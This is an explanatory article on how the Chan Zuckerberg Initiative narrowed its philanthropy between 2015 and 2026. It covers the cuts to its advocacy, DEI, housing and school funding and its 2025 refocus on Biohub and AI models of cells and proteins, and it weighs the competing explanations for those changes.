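# The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's 2025 refocus on Biohub and AI-powered science

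## The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative before 2025

In 2025 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropic company of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, ended what it called social advocacy funding, meaning grants for causes such as immigration reform and racial equity. It also closed its diversity programs and stopped funding a school and housing work. In November the couple made Biohub, their nonprofit biomedical research organisation, their main philanthropic effort. They explained in *An update from our founders* that they did so because AI might bring cures much sooner than they had once thought.

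Whether this was a sudden turn or the last step of a slow one depends on the ten years before it.

### The pledge and the company

Chan is a pediatrician. Zuckerberg founded Facebook and runs Meta, its parent company. On 1 December 2015 they published a letter to their newborn daughter, Max, in which they promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. Cavanagh (2015) reported in *Facebook CEO, Spouse Pledge Enormous Gift to Education, Health, Communities* that the shares were then worth $45 billion. The pledge is a percentage, so its dollar value has risen with the share price. Callahan (2025) put the Meta fortune behind CZI at $220 billion.

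The letter named four initial fields, quoted in Eastern Mirror as "personalised learning, curing disease, connecting people and building strong communities." The plans also included politics from the start. Facebook's securities filing on the pledge, reproduced in Inverse's *Mark Zuckerberg Will Put 99 Percent of His Facebook Stock*, listed "public advocacy" alongside philanthropy among the uses of the money.

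Donors usually carry out a promise like this through a private foundation, a tax-exempt charity that gets most of its money from one family. Chan and Zuckerberg instead chose a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business form. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review compares the two. US tax law bars a private foundation from lobbying and campaign politics. It also generally limits the foundation to 20% of any company's voting stock, requires it to pay out at least 5% of its assets each year, and makes it publish the names of its directors, top employees and large donors. These rules don't apply to an LLC, though it must still follow the lobbying and campaign finance rules that apply to everyone.

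The 20% limit mattered most to Zuckerberg. A foundation holding his shares would have had five years, or ten with an extension, to sell down to the limit or face a 200% tax on the excess. He would have lost control of Facebook. Marcus Owens, a former head of the tax authority's division for exempt organisations, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that an LLC would give the couple "absolute control and complete privacy."

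Zuckerberg answered critics of this arrangement within two days. As Fortune (2015) reported, he wrote that an LLC could fund nonprofits, make private investments and take part in policy debates, and that any net profit would go back into the mission. He added that the couple got no tax benefit from moving shares into the company and would owe capital gains tax when it sold them. That is true, but they gave up little by forgoing the deduction for giving to a foundation. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article, a donor who gives appreciated property to a private foundation can deduct at most 20% of a year's income, which is very little against a gift of $45 billion.

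The owners of an LLC can also close it and take the assets back, though nothing in the article or elsewhere suggests that Chan and Zuckerberg plan to do so. A foundation could also have made the 2025 cuts, since its board can drop programs. But unlike a foundation, an LLC doesn't need a separate board, a minimum yearly payout or a public tax return. CZI voluntarily publishes a list of its grants.

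In its first five years, CZI worked in many areas. In education, it built software for Summit Learning, a personalised teaching program, and Chan opened a free school with health care for poor families in East Palo Alto, near Meta's campus. A community team made local grants. A division called Justice and Opportunity worked on criminal justice, immigration and housing. David Plouffe, once a senior adviser to President Obama, led the policy work for a time.

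That division drew much of the press coverage but accounted for about 15% of the money. It had spent roughly $436 million by October 2020, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Big Changes Are Underway in CZI's Policy Funding*, while CZI's grants in all fields totaled more than $2.8 billion by the following January.

### Biohub and its vocabulary

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative launched a dedicated science program in September 2016. Zuckerberg (2016), in *Supporting Scientific Research to Cure, Prevent, or Manage All Diseases*, committed $3 billion over a decade and asked whether scientists could reach the goal in the title "within our children's lifetime." Elsewhere, Chan and Zuckerberg have set the deadline at the end of the century. The word "manage" means that the goal includes keeping a disease in check, for example with a daily pill.

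He argued that most breakthroughs came after someone invented a new tool for seeing, such as the telescope, the microscope or DNA sequencing, so a donor who wants cures should pay scientists and engineers to build instruments together. The first project was Biohub, with $600 million of the money. It brought together researchers from Stanford, UC San Francisco and UC Berkeley under Stephen Quake and Joe DeRisi. In *CZI Announces the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub*, Chan named Biohub's first two projects as a program on infectious disease and work on the Human Cell Atlas, an international effort to map every type of cell in the healthy body.

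The atlas leads straight to the terms that the founders now use when they argue for AI.

**Single-cell data** are measurements of individual cells, usually of which genes are active in each. Older methods ground up tissue and averaged the measurements over many cells, which hid rare diseased cells among healthy ones. A single-cell dataset is in effect a huge table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. CZI built a software platform, CELLxGENE, to collect and standardise these tables.

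**Perturbation data** record what happens to cells after an intervention, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. Data from undisturbed cells show only which genes tend to be active together, not which gene drives which. To learn that, scientists have to change one thing and measure again.

A **virtual cell** is an AI model meant to predict how a real cell behaves and how it responds to a change such as a drug or mutation. In her 2023 article *Why CZI is uniquely positioned to accelerate scientific progress through AI*, Chan gave the example of predicting how an immune cell will react to an infection. If such a model were accurate, a laboratory could try thousands of interventions on a computer and run real experiments only on the most promising. The virtual cell was still a goal when she wrote the article.

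A **protein language model** works at a smaller scale, on molecules. A protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each unit. Engineers train the model much as they train a chatbot on text, for example by hiding some letters and having it predict them. To predict well across millions of proteins, the model has to learn patterns that reflect how proteins fold and what they do.

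A **GPU** is the type of chip used to train and run large AI models. It does many simple calculations at once, and developers link hundreds or thousands of GPUs into a cluster. Few university laboratories can afford such a cluster, so Chan presented CZI's plan for a large one as a useful contribution from a philanthropy.

### 2020

In 2020 the couple managed to anger both Republicans and a good part of their own staff.

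In June 2020, weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, more than 70 CZI employees, most of whom worked on education, wrote to the founders to demand internal changes to combat systemic racism. In August, according to Inside Philanthropy, the Washington Post reported complaints from CZI's Black employee group that leaders had for years met calls for attention to racial equity with "resistance and exasperation." In November, *My experience of anti-Blackness at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative*, by former employee Holgado, contrasted the founders' public support for Black Lives Matter with his own treatment. He said that CZI had paid him less than colleagues who did similar work, and he filed a complaint with a California state agency. CZI told International Business Times that it had investigated his allegations and found them unsubstantiated, but the investigation was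 internal, so it settles little either way.

The founders responded in December in *2020 Annual Letter* (Chan and Zuckerberg, 2020). They promised $500 million over five years to groups leading the fight for racial equity, and said that equity had to be part of all of CZI's work, including science. Inside Philanthropy learned that $300 million of this was planned spending that CZI would redirect, and $200 million was new.

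The quarrel with Republicans was about election funding. In the autumn of 2020 the couple gave up to $350 million to the Center for Tech and Civic Life and $69.5 million to the Center for Election Innovation and Research. The two nonprofits passed most of it on to state and local election offices, which were short of money for a pandemic vote. Philadelphia bought high-speed machines to sort mail ballots, and officials described the grants as a lifeline in WMRA's *Private funding saved the 2020 election* (2022). The money went through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which donors recommend grants, and not through CZI. But the couple listed it in CZI's annual letter, which did little to make that separation clear.

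Republicans called the money "Zuckerbucks" and said it was meant to turn out Democrats. The Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022) summarizes both sides' arguments. One complaint alleged that all but one of the 25 largest recipients had favored Hillary Clinton in 2016. Another cited Pennsylvania, where the Center for Tech and Civic Life funded 10 of the 13 counties that Joe Biden won but only 12 of the 54 that Donald Trump won, and those 12 got 7% of the grant money in the state. The center replied that any election office could apply, and that more of its grants had gone to places that voted for Trump than to places that voted for Biden.

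Both sets of figures can be right. Big cities vote Democratic and have the most ballots to count, so they received the largest grants, while small Republican jurisdictions are more numerous. PolitiFact found that every jurisdiction that applied received a grant, from $5,000 for small townships to $19 million for New York City.

In July 2022 the commission found no reason to believe that Chan and Zuckerberg had broken the law. It considered only whether the gifts amounted to campaign contributions, not whether private donors should pay for public elections. Zuckerberg had already agreed with his critics that government should have provided the money. By March 2022 nearly a dozen Republican-led states had banned such donations.

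### The narrowing, 2021 to 2024

CZI began to step back from politics almost immediately. In January 2021 it announced that it would hand its criminal justice work to a new organisation, the Just Trust, with $350 million over five years (Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, 2021). It would keep its housing work but move its immigration grants to FWD.us, an advocacy group the couple had helped start in 2013, with $100 million over three years.

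CZI said that independent groups could do the work better. The $350 million commitment gives that explanation some support, since it was more than twice what CZI had committed to criminal justice until then. Inside Philanthropy suggested another motive, that distance would protect the founders from looking partisan and the grantees from Zuckerberg's reputation. O'Donovan and Nix (2025), in *The Chan-Zuckerbergs stopped funding social causes. 400 kids lost their school*, report that insiders similarly saw the move as part of a strategy to remove CZI's name from a sensitive subject. The Independent, relaying the New York Times, adds that Zuckerberg had grown frustrated with criticism from liberal staff after the 2020 protests. These motives are compatible, since the founders could have believed that the cause would do better without them and also been glad to leave it.

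CZI has since changed how it describes the handover. In an editor's note now above the 2021 announcement, it presents the two grants as part of a transition to science, education and local communities, and says that it has paid them in full and wound down its advocacy funding. In the original announcement, CZI said that it remained committed to advocacy and "will continue to expand and support these types of investments" through outside groups. The 2021 move set an end date for the money, but CZI did not announce an exit from advocacy at the time.

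In December 2021, CZI pledged a further $3.4 billion to science over 10 to 15 years, part of it for a network of new Biohubs, as Offord reported in *CZI Pledges Billions More Dollars in Science Funding*. Zuckerberg explained why in a public conversation that week, transcribed in Biohub's *Listen*. He said that people got better results the closer together they physically worked, and that tools CZI's engineers built alone and then handed to scientists had done less well than tools the two groups developed together. Biohubs in Chicago and New York followed.

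CZI cut its education work next. In August 2023 it laid off 48 people from the education team, about 30% of the team by one insider's count, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Recent Layoffs Raise Questions About the Future of Education Funding at CZI*. It also ended its education policy grants. Sandra Liu Huang, the head of education, told staff that the remaining grants would shift towards supporting classroom products, and Chan wrote that the changes would let the team "move forward with focus and clarity." Some staff didn't believe it, and one person told Business Insider that they gave the education work "two more years."

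Chan formally announced the shift in January 2024, writing in an email to all staff that CZI now had "a bolder, clearer identity as a science-first philanthropy" (reprinted in full in Entrepreneur's *Priscilla Chan Says the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) Is Now a 'Science-Focused'*). CZI and the Biohubs had mostly operated separately, which she said could slow them down, so she merged their operations. Josué Estrada, the first chief operating officer, who had come from the software company Salesforce, was leaving, and Marc Malandro, who had run CZI's science operations, would take over an expanded version of his job on 1 March.

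Chan wrote that CZI "remains committed to our work in Education and our local communities," and Malandro repeated the point in his own email. Neither named a sum or a date, and neither mentioned housing, immigration, criminal justice or racial equity, although the five-year racial equity pledge had almost two years left.

That summer, there was some work behind the promise, at least on education. Chan devoted several paragraphs of her August letter for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, *Our Progress Leveraging AI To Speed Up Biomedical Research* (2024), to AI for schools. Her team was piloting Lit Booster, a tool that writes reading exercises to suit a pupil's interests and reading level, and was working out what shared AI infrastructure teachers might need.

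## The 2025 cuts to advocacy, diversity programs, housing and schools

Meta ended its diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs on 10 January 2025. CZI managers asked on an internal chat channel whether their organisation would "reaffirm" its values. Mark Gundacker, the head of people, told them that CZI set its policies separately and that Meta's decision did not affect CZI's DEI work. He asked them to pass this on to any employee with questions. Newcombe recounts the exchange in *Chan Zuckerberg Is Reportedly Killing Funding for Non-Profits Associated With ‘DEI’*, drawing on the Guardian's reporting.

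Less than six weeks later, CZI closed its own DEI team.

### The February memo

Marc Malandro, CZI's chief operating officer, distinguished an old decision from some new ones in an email to staff on 18 February, which CZI published as *Refining Our Focus* (2025). Fox News, which was first to report the story, did not make this distinction and said that CZI had ended both its DEI programs and its advocacy that day.

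Malandro wrote that CZI had decided "a few years ago" to wind down its social advocacy funding, including for immigration reform and racial equity, and had since stopped it. He said that CZI had completed the five-year equity program it announced in 2020 and would honor a few remaining multi-year grants, none of which would support political activism.

CZI closed its diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility team and moved its three members to other jobs. It also ended its Diverse Slate Practice of interviewing candidates from varied backgrounds for every opening. Employee groups could continue if they were open to everyone. In the paragraph explaining the team's closure, Malandro cited "the shifting regulatory and legal landscape" and did not mention science.

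His account of the old decision mostly holds up, with two reservations. The five-year racial equity pledge would have run to the end of 2025, but he declared it complete ten months early. CZI may have committed all the money by then, but he gave no figures. He also wrote that he was reiterating the decision to leave advocacy, but CZI had announced no such decision in 2021 or in January 2024.

The best evidence that CZI planned the cuts well before 2025 is FWD.us, the immigration group that Zuckerberg helped start. Lutz (2025), in *Billionaire philanthropy's growing divide*, cites a Business Insider report that by late 2022 CZI was already giving the group "foundational" money to tide it over until their partnership ended. CZI therefore began preparing to end the funding two years before Trump won. In 2025, for the first time, FWD.us received nothing from Zuckerberg, Chan or CZI, and in April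 they formally split. The public learned of the split only in December, through Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Cut Ties With Pro-Immigration Organization He Founded* (2025) and similar reports. Lutz thinks the timing looks like an alignment with the Trump era, which may be right about the formal split.

### Grants, jobs and housing

CZI also made cuts in 2025 that Malandro had not listed, including one within science. It cancelled its Science Diversity Leadership awards. *Silent, Defiant, Private* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) describes the awards as supporting nonwhite mid-career researchers at medical schools and research institutions. Chan had defended them on scientific grounds, writing that support for Black, Latino and Indigenous researchers "advances biomedicine." Marcus, in *Mark Zuckerberg’s charity backing away from DEI and political spending after Trump*, lists the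 end of diversity-focused funding for scientists among the year's changes. A wish to concentrate on science doesn't explain this cut very well, since the money was already going to scientists.

CZI also laid off part of its community team, which worked on affordable housing, local nonprofits and help for underrepresented entrepreneurs. About half the housing staff lost their jobs, according to *Many Bay Area housing orgs are caught up* (Talerico, 2025), an article first published in the Mercury News. CZI had put nearly $200 million into California housing since 2018. In spring 2025, it told many of the groups it funded that it would not renew their grants.

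An old decision does not explain the housing cuts well. In 2021 CZI said it would keep this work. In April 2024, at the fifth anniversary of a housing initiative the couple had started with $50 million, Chan said its purpose was to make homes affordable and promote "racial equity and economic inclusion." Malandro's memo did not list housing among the advocacy work CZI had left. CZI told Talerico that it was winding down the statewide program by the end of 2026 because it was deepening its focus on biomedical research. It also said it would keep investing in Bay Area housing.

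Many grantees could not easily replace CZI's funding. CZI often paid for a group's general running costs, while other funders pay for particular projects, so its departure affected salaries and rent. It was the second-largest donor to East Bay Housing Organizations, an advocacy group in Oakland whose grant ran only to February 2026. The group says CZI was also ending its support for other Bay Area nonprofits that work on affordable housing and homelessness. Some research groups, including the Terner Center for Housing Innovation, kept their funding. The San Francisco Foundation said it would spend an extra $15 million from its endowment to help organizations in the region.

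CZI continued to give locally. In September 2025 it named new recipients of its Community Fund, which makes two-year grants of up to $200,000 to nonprofits in San Mateo County, including some that work on housing (Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, 2025). But it had apparently changed who could apply. Newcombe reports that Adriana Ayala, who leads the Chicana Latina Foundation, told the San Francisco Standard that a CZI program officer had called her group ineligible because it served a targeted population.

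The staff cuts continued into 2026, when CZI cut 70 jobs, about 8% of its workforce, as it moved further into biomedical research (Lake, 2026, *The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative cut 70 jobs as the Meta CEO’s philanthropy*). CZI moved some people to other teams, but it now mostly wanted researchers, data scientists and computational biologists.

### The Primary School

The Primary School, a free school in East Palo Alto, also closed. Chan and the educator Meredith Liu had opened it in 2016 with 40 pupils. Chan had seen as a doctor and teacher that schools, clinics and family services rarely work together, and she wanted one institution to do all three jobs. Staff worked with local clinics to find families in need. Children got free dental checkups and screening for developmental problems, and parents got coaching and mental health support. Public schools could copy the model if it narrowed the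 gap between poor and rich children.

CZI paid for nearly all of this. O'Donovan and Nix call it the school's sole donor. *Chan Zuckerberg Abandon Model School They Funded* (Ravitch, 2026) quotes at length a Wall Street Journal article by Laura J. Nelson, which calls CZI the main funder and puts its total at more than $125 million. CZI told Nelson that it had meant for public money to take over eventually, and that Chan had looked for other donors. Other donors were hard to find. Jean-Claude Brizard, who chairs the school's board, asked why anyone would give to a school that one of the world's richest people already funded.

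The teaching went less well than the health care. Two principals left in the early years. Katherine Carter, a former school administrator who arrived in 2019 to examine the academic problems, found that staff were not using research-backed methods to teach reading. The pandemic then set literacy back further. Chan stepped down as board chair in 2023, the year that Liu died unexpectedly, and former leaders told O'Donovan and Nix that she had grown distant as results faltered.

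According to a Stanford University report that Nelson cites, 26% of the school's pupils in third grade and above met the literacy standard in spring 2025, compared with 14% of local pupils and 47% statewide. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the school sought out children with high needs, three in four of whom spoke another language at home, but their parents had also chosen to apply. A better test would compare children who won a place by lottery with those who lost. The school did well on health. About 85% of its pupils had their yearly checkup, compared with 55% of children in the county on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

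In April 2025 The Primary School announced that both its sites would close after the 2025–26 school year. It called the decision very difficult but gave no reason. The board had voted unanimously to close after learning that CZI would stop funding the school. CZI told Nelson that the decision was the board's. That was formally true, but in practice CZI made the decision when it withdrew the money. Brizard said the board would not have voted to close without its biggest funder's agreement.

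In June 2025 Chan and CZI declined to explain the decision to O'Donovan and Nix. By 2026 CZI was saying that it had considered academic results, not cost, and Chan had told The Wall Street Journal that outcomes were not where anyone would have wanted them. In 2018 she had told CNN that seeing the full effect of such work would take patience. One former administrator recalled that leaders of a similar school had advised allowing 20 years.

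Reports differ on how many children lost their school, mainly because some count one site and others count both. For the East Palo Alto site, the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Zuck-linked school to close next year* (2025) gives 443 and Dominguez's *Looming Closure of Zuckerberg-Funded School Raises Concerns in East Palo Alto* gives "over 400." Alexander's *Zuckerberg-funded Silicon Valley school to shutter next year* (2025) gives 543 pupils across both sites, which would leave about 100 at the smaller preschool across the bay in San Leandro. Nelson's figure of "nearly 540" in the final year also covers both sites.

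CZI promised $50 million over five years to reduce the effects of the closure. The school district received $26.5 million in May 2025. In *CZI Announces Investments in East Palo Alto and Belle Haven* (2026), CZI reported putting $3.6 million into nearly 550 education savings accounts, with $10,000 for each older child, $2,500 for each preschooler and $1,000 for each younger one. It also gave $7 million to three local organisations, which will continue the parent coaching, open clinics in more schools and screen young children for developmental problems. Parts of the school's model will therefore continue, but families will no longer find them all in one place. If the district's grant counts towards the promise, CZI had accounted for about $37 million of it by April 2026.

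Parents learned of the closure at a meeting called at short notice. Many attended by video, and some hung up in anger. Shannon Todd, who had three children at the school, had relied on it for disability testing and help with health care. She tried unsuccessfully to get Chan to meet the families. Others told O'Donovan and Nix that the savings accounts felt small compared with the costs ahead.

The Ravenswood public school district had closed two schools around the time The Primary School opened, and now had to take in many of the children. CZI agreed to pay for teaching them through 2031. William Eger, the district's finance chief, warned of "long-term financial pressure" after that, and the district considered turning one of its campuses into housing. By March 2026 it expected enrollment to rise 20% and proposed a bond measure to pay for the extra room, according to *Closure of Zuckerberg-backed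 Bay Area school triggers enrollment overload* (2026).

Every teacher came back for the last year. The school's only class of eighth-graders graduated in June 2026, and then it shut.

### Learning Commons

CZI kept its education team but gave it a different job. In September, head of education Sandra Liu Huang announced in Learning Commons' *Scaling proven learning practices* (2025) that CZI's education work would be called Learning Commons and would build free resources for companies that make AI tools for teachers.

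The first resource, Knowledge Graph, is a dataset of all 50 states' academic standards in English, math, science and social studies. For math, the team also broke the standards down into smaller skills and recorded which skills a pupil needs before learning others. Developers can give this data to a chatbot so that its lesson plans match a given state's standards, and the team built a connection to Anthropic's Claude for this purpose. The second resource, Evaluators, is a set of AI models that check the output of other AI models. The early ones assess whether a reading passage suits third- and fourth-graders, based on the difficulty of its words and sentences.

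This continues the AI work that Chan described in 2024. It could help teachers anywhere, whereas The Primary School served a few hundred children at great expense. But Huang reported no classroom results, so it isn't yet clear whether the new approach helps pupils more than the school whose scores disappointed Chan.

### The dispute over motive

CZI has consistently said it made these changes to focus. A spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard that CZI's "science vision" drove its strategy, and Jane Packer, the communications director, told O'Donovan and Nix that technology for scientists had been a core mission since the beginning. CZI told Nelson there was no evidence that the couple's attendance at Trump's inauguration had influenced the school vote. Brizard called the timing "an unfortunate coincidence."

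Critics see the cuts as Zuckerberg making peace with Trump, who had threatened him. During the 2024 campaign, Trump said Zuckerberg would spend life in prison if he interfered in the election. After Trump won, Zuckerberg visited him at Mar-a-Lago, and the Trump adviser Stephen Miller said Zuckerberg wanted to be "a supporter of and a participant in this change," as Marcus reports. Meta then put Trump's ally Dana White on its board and ended its US fact-checking program. Alexander lists the end of DEI at CZI among the changes Zuckerberg made across his businesses to align them with the new administration.

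The memo's wording adds to the suspicion. Malandro wrote that CZI had reviewed its programs in view of "the current legal and policy landscape." In January, Meta had attributed its own cuts to changes in "the legal and policy landscape," as Walker reported in *Meta Terminates Its DEI Programs Days Before Trump Inauguration*. The phrase is common legal language, so the match doesn't prove that Meta and CZI coordinated, but it does make Gundacker's assurance hard to believe.

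Some people inside CZI described a narrower motive, fear of lawsuits. Two current or former employees told the Standard that at one meeting Mark Kim, the general counsel, called CZI a "political target" because of its founders and said it wanted to avoid litigation. One housing group first heard that it might keep its grant because it did little DEI work, but later learned that CZI's lawyers had found references to DEI on its website and that it would get no more money. Several people familiar with the decisions told Talerico that the housing cuts were partly about DEI. They all spoke anonymously, but their accounts were consistent.

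The cuts were also consistent with the legal threat at the time. In his first weeks back in office, Trump ordered federal agencies to look for possible "illegal" DEI practices at large organisations, including foundations with more than $500 million in assets. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that agencies were to search funders' websites for words such as "diversity." CZI had $6.3 billion in assets in 2023, so it had good reason to worry. Its lawyers seem to have run a similar search on its grantees.

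CZI's long-planned focus on science explains why it stopped funding FWD.us, let its racial equity grants expire and moved from schools to software. All three changes continue a trend that began in 2021, when a Democrat was president. The focus on science also explains some of the housing cuts. It does little to explain why CZI closed a three-person team, which freed almost no money for research, or why it cancelled awards to scientists and turned a Latina group away from a fund it kept open.

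Legal and political pressure explains those decisions much better. CZI announced no change to its scientific plans between Gundacker's assurance and Malandro's memo, but the government's threat to investigate DEI was new. Malandro himself gave the legal landscape as a reason, so the critics are partly repeating what CZI had already said. It is harder to know whether Zuckerberg also wanted to please Trump, because legal caution alone would have led to many of the same cuts.

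The Primary School's loss of funding could be explained either way. Before the election, the school already had weak results and no second donor, and Chan had left its board. Any of these might have led CZI to stop paying eventually, but none explains why it did so in the spring of 2025.

Chan's view of the politics is not public. In *A Chan of Heart*, Peretz (2025) reports that, according to insiders, Chan had become a proxy in a battle between her husband's company and CZI's progressive staff.

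Other big funders faced the same threat, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy found in late February that CZI was the exception among large grant makers in closing its DEI programs. The Barr Foundation said it had changed nothing, and the Public Welfare Foundation promised not to "scrub websites." Many others, including the Ford and Gates foundations, did not comment, so they could have retreated more quietly. MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder, gave away about $7.1 billion in 2025, according to Lutz, much of it to historically Black and tribal colleges. Scott doesn't run a company that the government regulates, which may make defiance less risky for her than for Zuckerberg.

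Some commentators think CZI did the right thing whatever its reasons. An essay in Philanthropy Daily argues that Americans have long distrusted the giving of the very rich, and that donors protect philanthropy by keeping to causes almost everyone accepts. When John D. Rockefeller met opposition in Congress to a federal charter for his foundation, he offered, among other concessions, to limit its grants to science, medicine and other uncontroversial purposes. In the 1960s the Ford Foundation moved into social policy, and in 1969 Congress imposed a minimum payout and a tax on all foundations. On this view, Chan and Zuckerberg have returned to the limits Rockefeller proposed, which is prudent even if they did so to protect Meta.

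This is a reasonable case for leaving immigration policy and election funding to others. It is a weaker defence of closing a free school, which few people would call political advocacy, though the essay also points to the school's mediocre results. Kyra Brown, an activist whose family has lived in East Palo Alto for four generations, raised a separate objection that would apply equally to a laboratory. She told O'Donovan and Nix that when a donor's promises are not legally binding, the donor can leave and the community has to deal with what follows.

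## Biohub as the main focus and the founders' case for AI

On 6 November 2025 Chan and Zuckerberg announced that all their scientific teams were becoming one organisation, Biohub, which would get the "vast majority" of the couple's resources. They wrote that CZI, which had created Biohub, would now serve as "infrastructure and support" for their initiatives.

Chan and Zuckerberg didn't say what share counts as a vast majority. Science had probably already received more than half of their giving. In a June 2025 letter, *Why we're going all in on biology and AI*, Chan put the couple's total giving over nine years at more than $7 billion, and about $4 billion had gone to basic science by November. In June she still promised "meaningful resources" for education and the local community, but in November the couple wrote only that their other efforts would continue.

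The main newcomer was EvolutionaryScale, a company of about 50 people that built protein language models. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Alex Rives, became Biohub's head of science, responsible for laboratory biology and data as well as AI. Biohub (2025) announced that the team would "join", while Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* reported that CZI bought the company on undisclosed terms. In Latent Space's interview *Biohub for Non-Biologists*, Zuckerberg said that putting an AI researcher in charge of the whole program showed how much he expected from AI.

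Biohub committed itself to four scientific challenges:

- build a single AI model of the cell that predicts how cells behave in the body
- develop imaging systems that show biological processes in much finer detail
- make instruments that measure and adjust inflammation as it happens
- use AI to reprogram the immune system to detect, prevent and treat disease early

As an example of the immune work, Chan told Latent Space that researchers at the New York Biohub are trying to engineer a cell that travels to the heart, checks for dangerous plaque and records the result in its own DNA. The cell would then burst, releasing the DNA for a test to detect. She admitted it sounded like science fiction but called it realistic.

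Much of this continued earlier work. The Biohubs were already building microscopes and inflammation sensors, and two of the four challenges don't mention AI. The new parts were Rives and his team, the larger computing target and the promise to put Biohub ahead of everything else.

### Money, computing and staff

Ortutay reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Priscilla Chan shift philanthropy focus to how AI can accelerate* (2025) that the couple had given $4 billion to basic science since 2016. That exceeds the $3 billion they promised in 2016 for the decade, even without the cost of running their computer cluster. Biohub said it was on track to double the amount over the next ten years, with an operating budget of about $1 billion a year. This could mean another $8 billion or a running total of $8 billion. The first reading fits better, since the budget would come to about $10 billion over ten years.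 Both figures are forecasts that the couple are not obliged to meet.

Biohub also planned to expand its computing tenfold, to 10,000 GPUs by 2028, which implies that it had about 1,000 at the time. The 10,000-GPU cluster was still a target, although Latent Space introduced it as if it already existed.

CZI's job cuts in January 2026 fell mainly on technical staff. On 28 January it told 71 people that they would lose their jobs on 30 March, according to Redwood City Pulse, which drew on state layoff records. Thirty-eight worked in Redwood City, 32 remotely and one in San Francisco. Amanda Anthony, Redwood City's economic development manager, had expected CZI to cut staff who did social work and was surprised to see software engineers, AI engineers and data scientists on the list.

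CZI laid off AI engineers even as it went "all in" on AI. A spokesperson told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the new work "requires new kinds of expertise and capabilities," and CZI was hiring other data scientists in New York at the time. It probably wanted people who could train models on biological data, and many of its existing engineers had done other work. Those who left received 16 weeks' base pay, health insurance and $10,000.

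CZI is staying in Redwood City. In early 2025, its imaging institute leased 225,000 square feet there in a deal the San Mateo Daily Journal valued at $375 million. The institute expects to move in during 2027.

### The founders' argument

Chan and Zuckerberg made their case in the June and November letters, at a launch event on the evening of 5 November and in interviews. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

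1. Medicine can't cure many diseases because nobody knows what goes wrong inside the cells.
2. Shared tools, built over 10 to 15 years, do more to fix this than work on any one disease.
3. An AI model trained on enough data about cells could predict what they will do, so scientists could run experiments on a computer.
4. Scientists might then make decades of discoveries in months.
5. Science is therefore the best use of the couple's money.

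**Ignorance about cells.** As a pediatrician, Chan treated children with rare diseases, and she wrote in June that basic research was "their only hope" of a better life. She told Latent Space that when a family seeks a diagnosis now, the laboratory might find three unusual variants in the patient's genes, but no one can tell the parents whether any of them matters. Common illnesses have a similar problem. A doctor picks an antidepressant more or less by habit, and the patient takes it for months before anyone knows whether it works.

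This justifies the whole program only if people stay sick mainly because scientists don't understand their diseases. That is often true of rare genetic diseases, but for many others a treatment exists and doesn't reach the patient. Zuckerberg accepts this, and told Latent Space that getting a known cure out to the world is "a huge thing", which he leaves to the Gates Foundation and others. The couple's own school is an example of better access to care. Its pupils were far more likely to have a yearly checkup than other poor children in the county, a difference that didn't depend on advances in cell biology.

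The founders put building tools ahead of targeting particular diseases. Chan said at the launch that they were "intentionally not choosing" a disease because she wanted to make every scientist better and bolder. Zuckerberg pointed to a gap in funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, spends far more than any donor but mostly gives fairly small grants to individual scientists. A new kind of microscope can take more than a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. In a second interview, a16z's *Mark Zuckerberg & Priscilla Chan* (2025), the couple argued that these small grants can't pay for projects on the scale of $100 million.

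The founders' best evidence is CELLxGENE, CZI's platform for single-cell data. Chan told Latent Space that it held data on 125 million cells, and that CZI was responsible for only about a quarter of them. Other laboratories contributed the rest once the platform made sharing easy. She added that nobody becomes a professor by analysing the 120 millionth cell, so ordinary career incentives would not have produced the collection.

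Both founders also mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein shapes, which learned from public data that scientists had gathered over about 30 years. AlphaFold is a strong argument for shared data but a weaker one for Biohub, since DeepMind built it without laboratories that collected data to suit the model. Zuckerberg replies that scientists used to collect data to study it themselves, and that they could get further by choosing experiments based on what a model would learn from them. His claim is plausible, but AlphaFold's success isn't evidence for it.

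The tools also have to reach people who will use them. Biohub doesn't plan to develop treatments itself, so its results depend on outside scientists and then on companies, hospitals and health agencies.

The founders don't think computing power alone will make biological prediction possible. Biohub's *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology* states that the problem "cannot be solved by computation alone" and calls for new ways to measure cells. Zuckerberg expects to build up from models of proteins to models of cells and eventually of the whole immune system.

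The founders' case for AI has two versions, and the modest one requires much less of the model. In that version, a model suggests ideas, scientists choose which to test, and the results go back into the model. Chan thinks even this would change which projects researchers choose. Those with limited grants choose safe projects, "singles or doubles" in her baseball terms, and a model that weeded out bad ideas would let them try riskier ones. The model would only need to be somewhat more accurate than a good scientist's hunches.

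In the ambitious version, computer models replace much of the laboratory work. To do this, a model must correctly predict the effects of interventions that nobody has tried, in cells unlike those it was trained on. Zuckerberg told Latent Space that there was "some chance over time" of this but that the modest version would come first. The launch announcement gave more space to the ambitious version, describing virtual experiments "at a scale and pace far beyond what's possible in the lab."

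No one knows how much data would be enough. *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸*, an October 2026 article in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, relayed Rives's estimate that existing datasets cover hundreds of millions of cells and that accurate prediction may take billions or even trillions. The shortfall could therefore be tenfold or several thousandfold.

Biohub said cautiously that it "might eventually become possible" to make decades of discoveries in months. As evidence of acceleration, Chan noted that the Human Cell Atlas took about ten years to reach its present size, whereas Biohub's Billion Cells Project was taking months at a fraction of the price. That is a real gain, but only in how fast scientists can collect one type of measurement.

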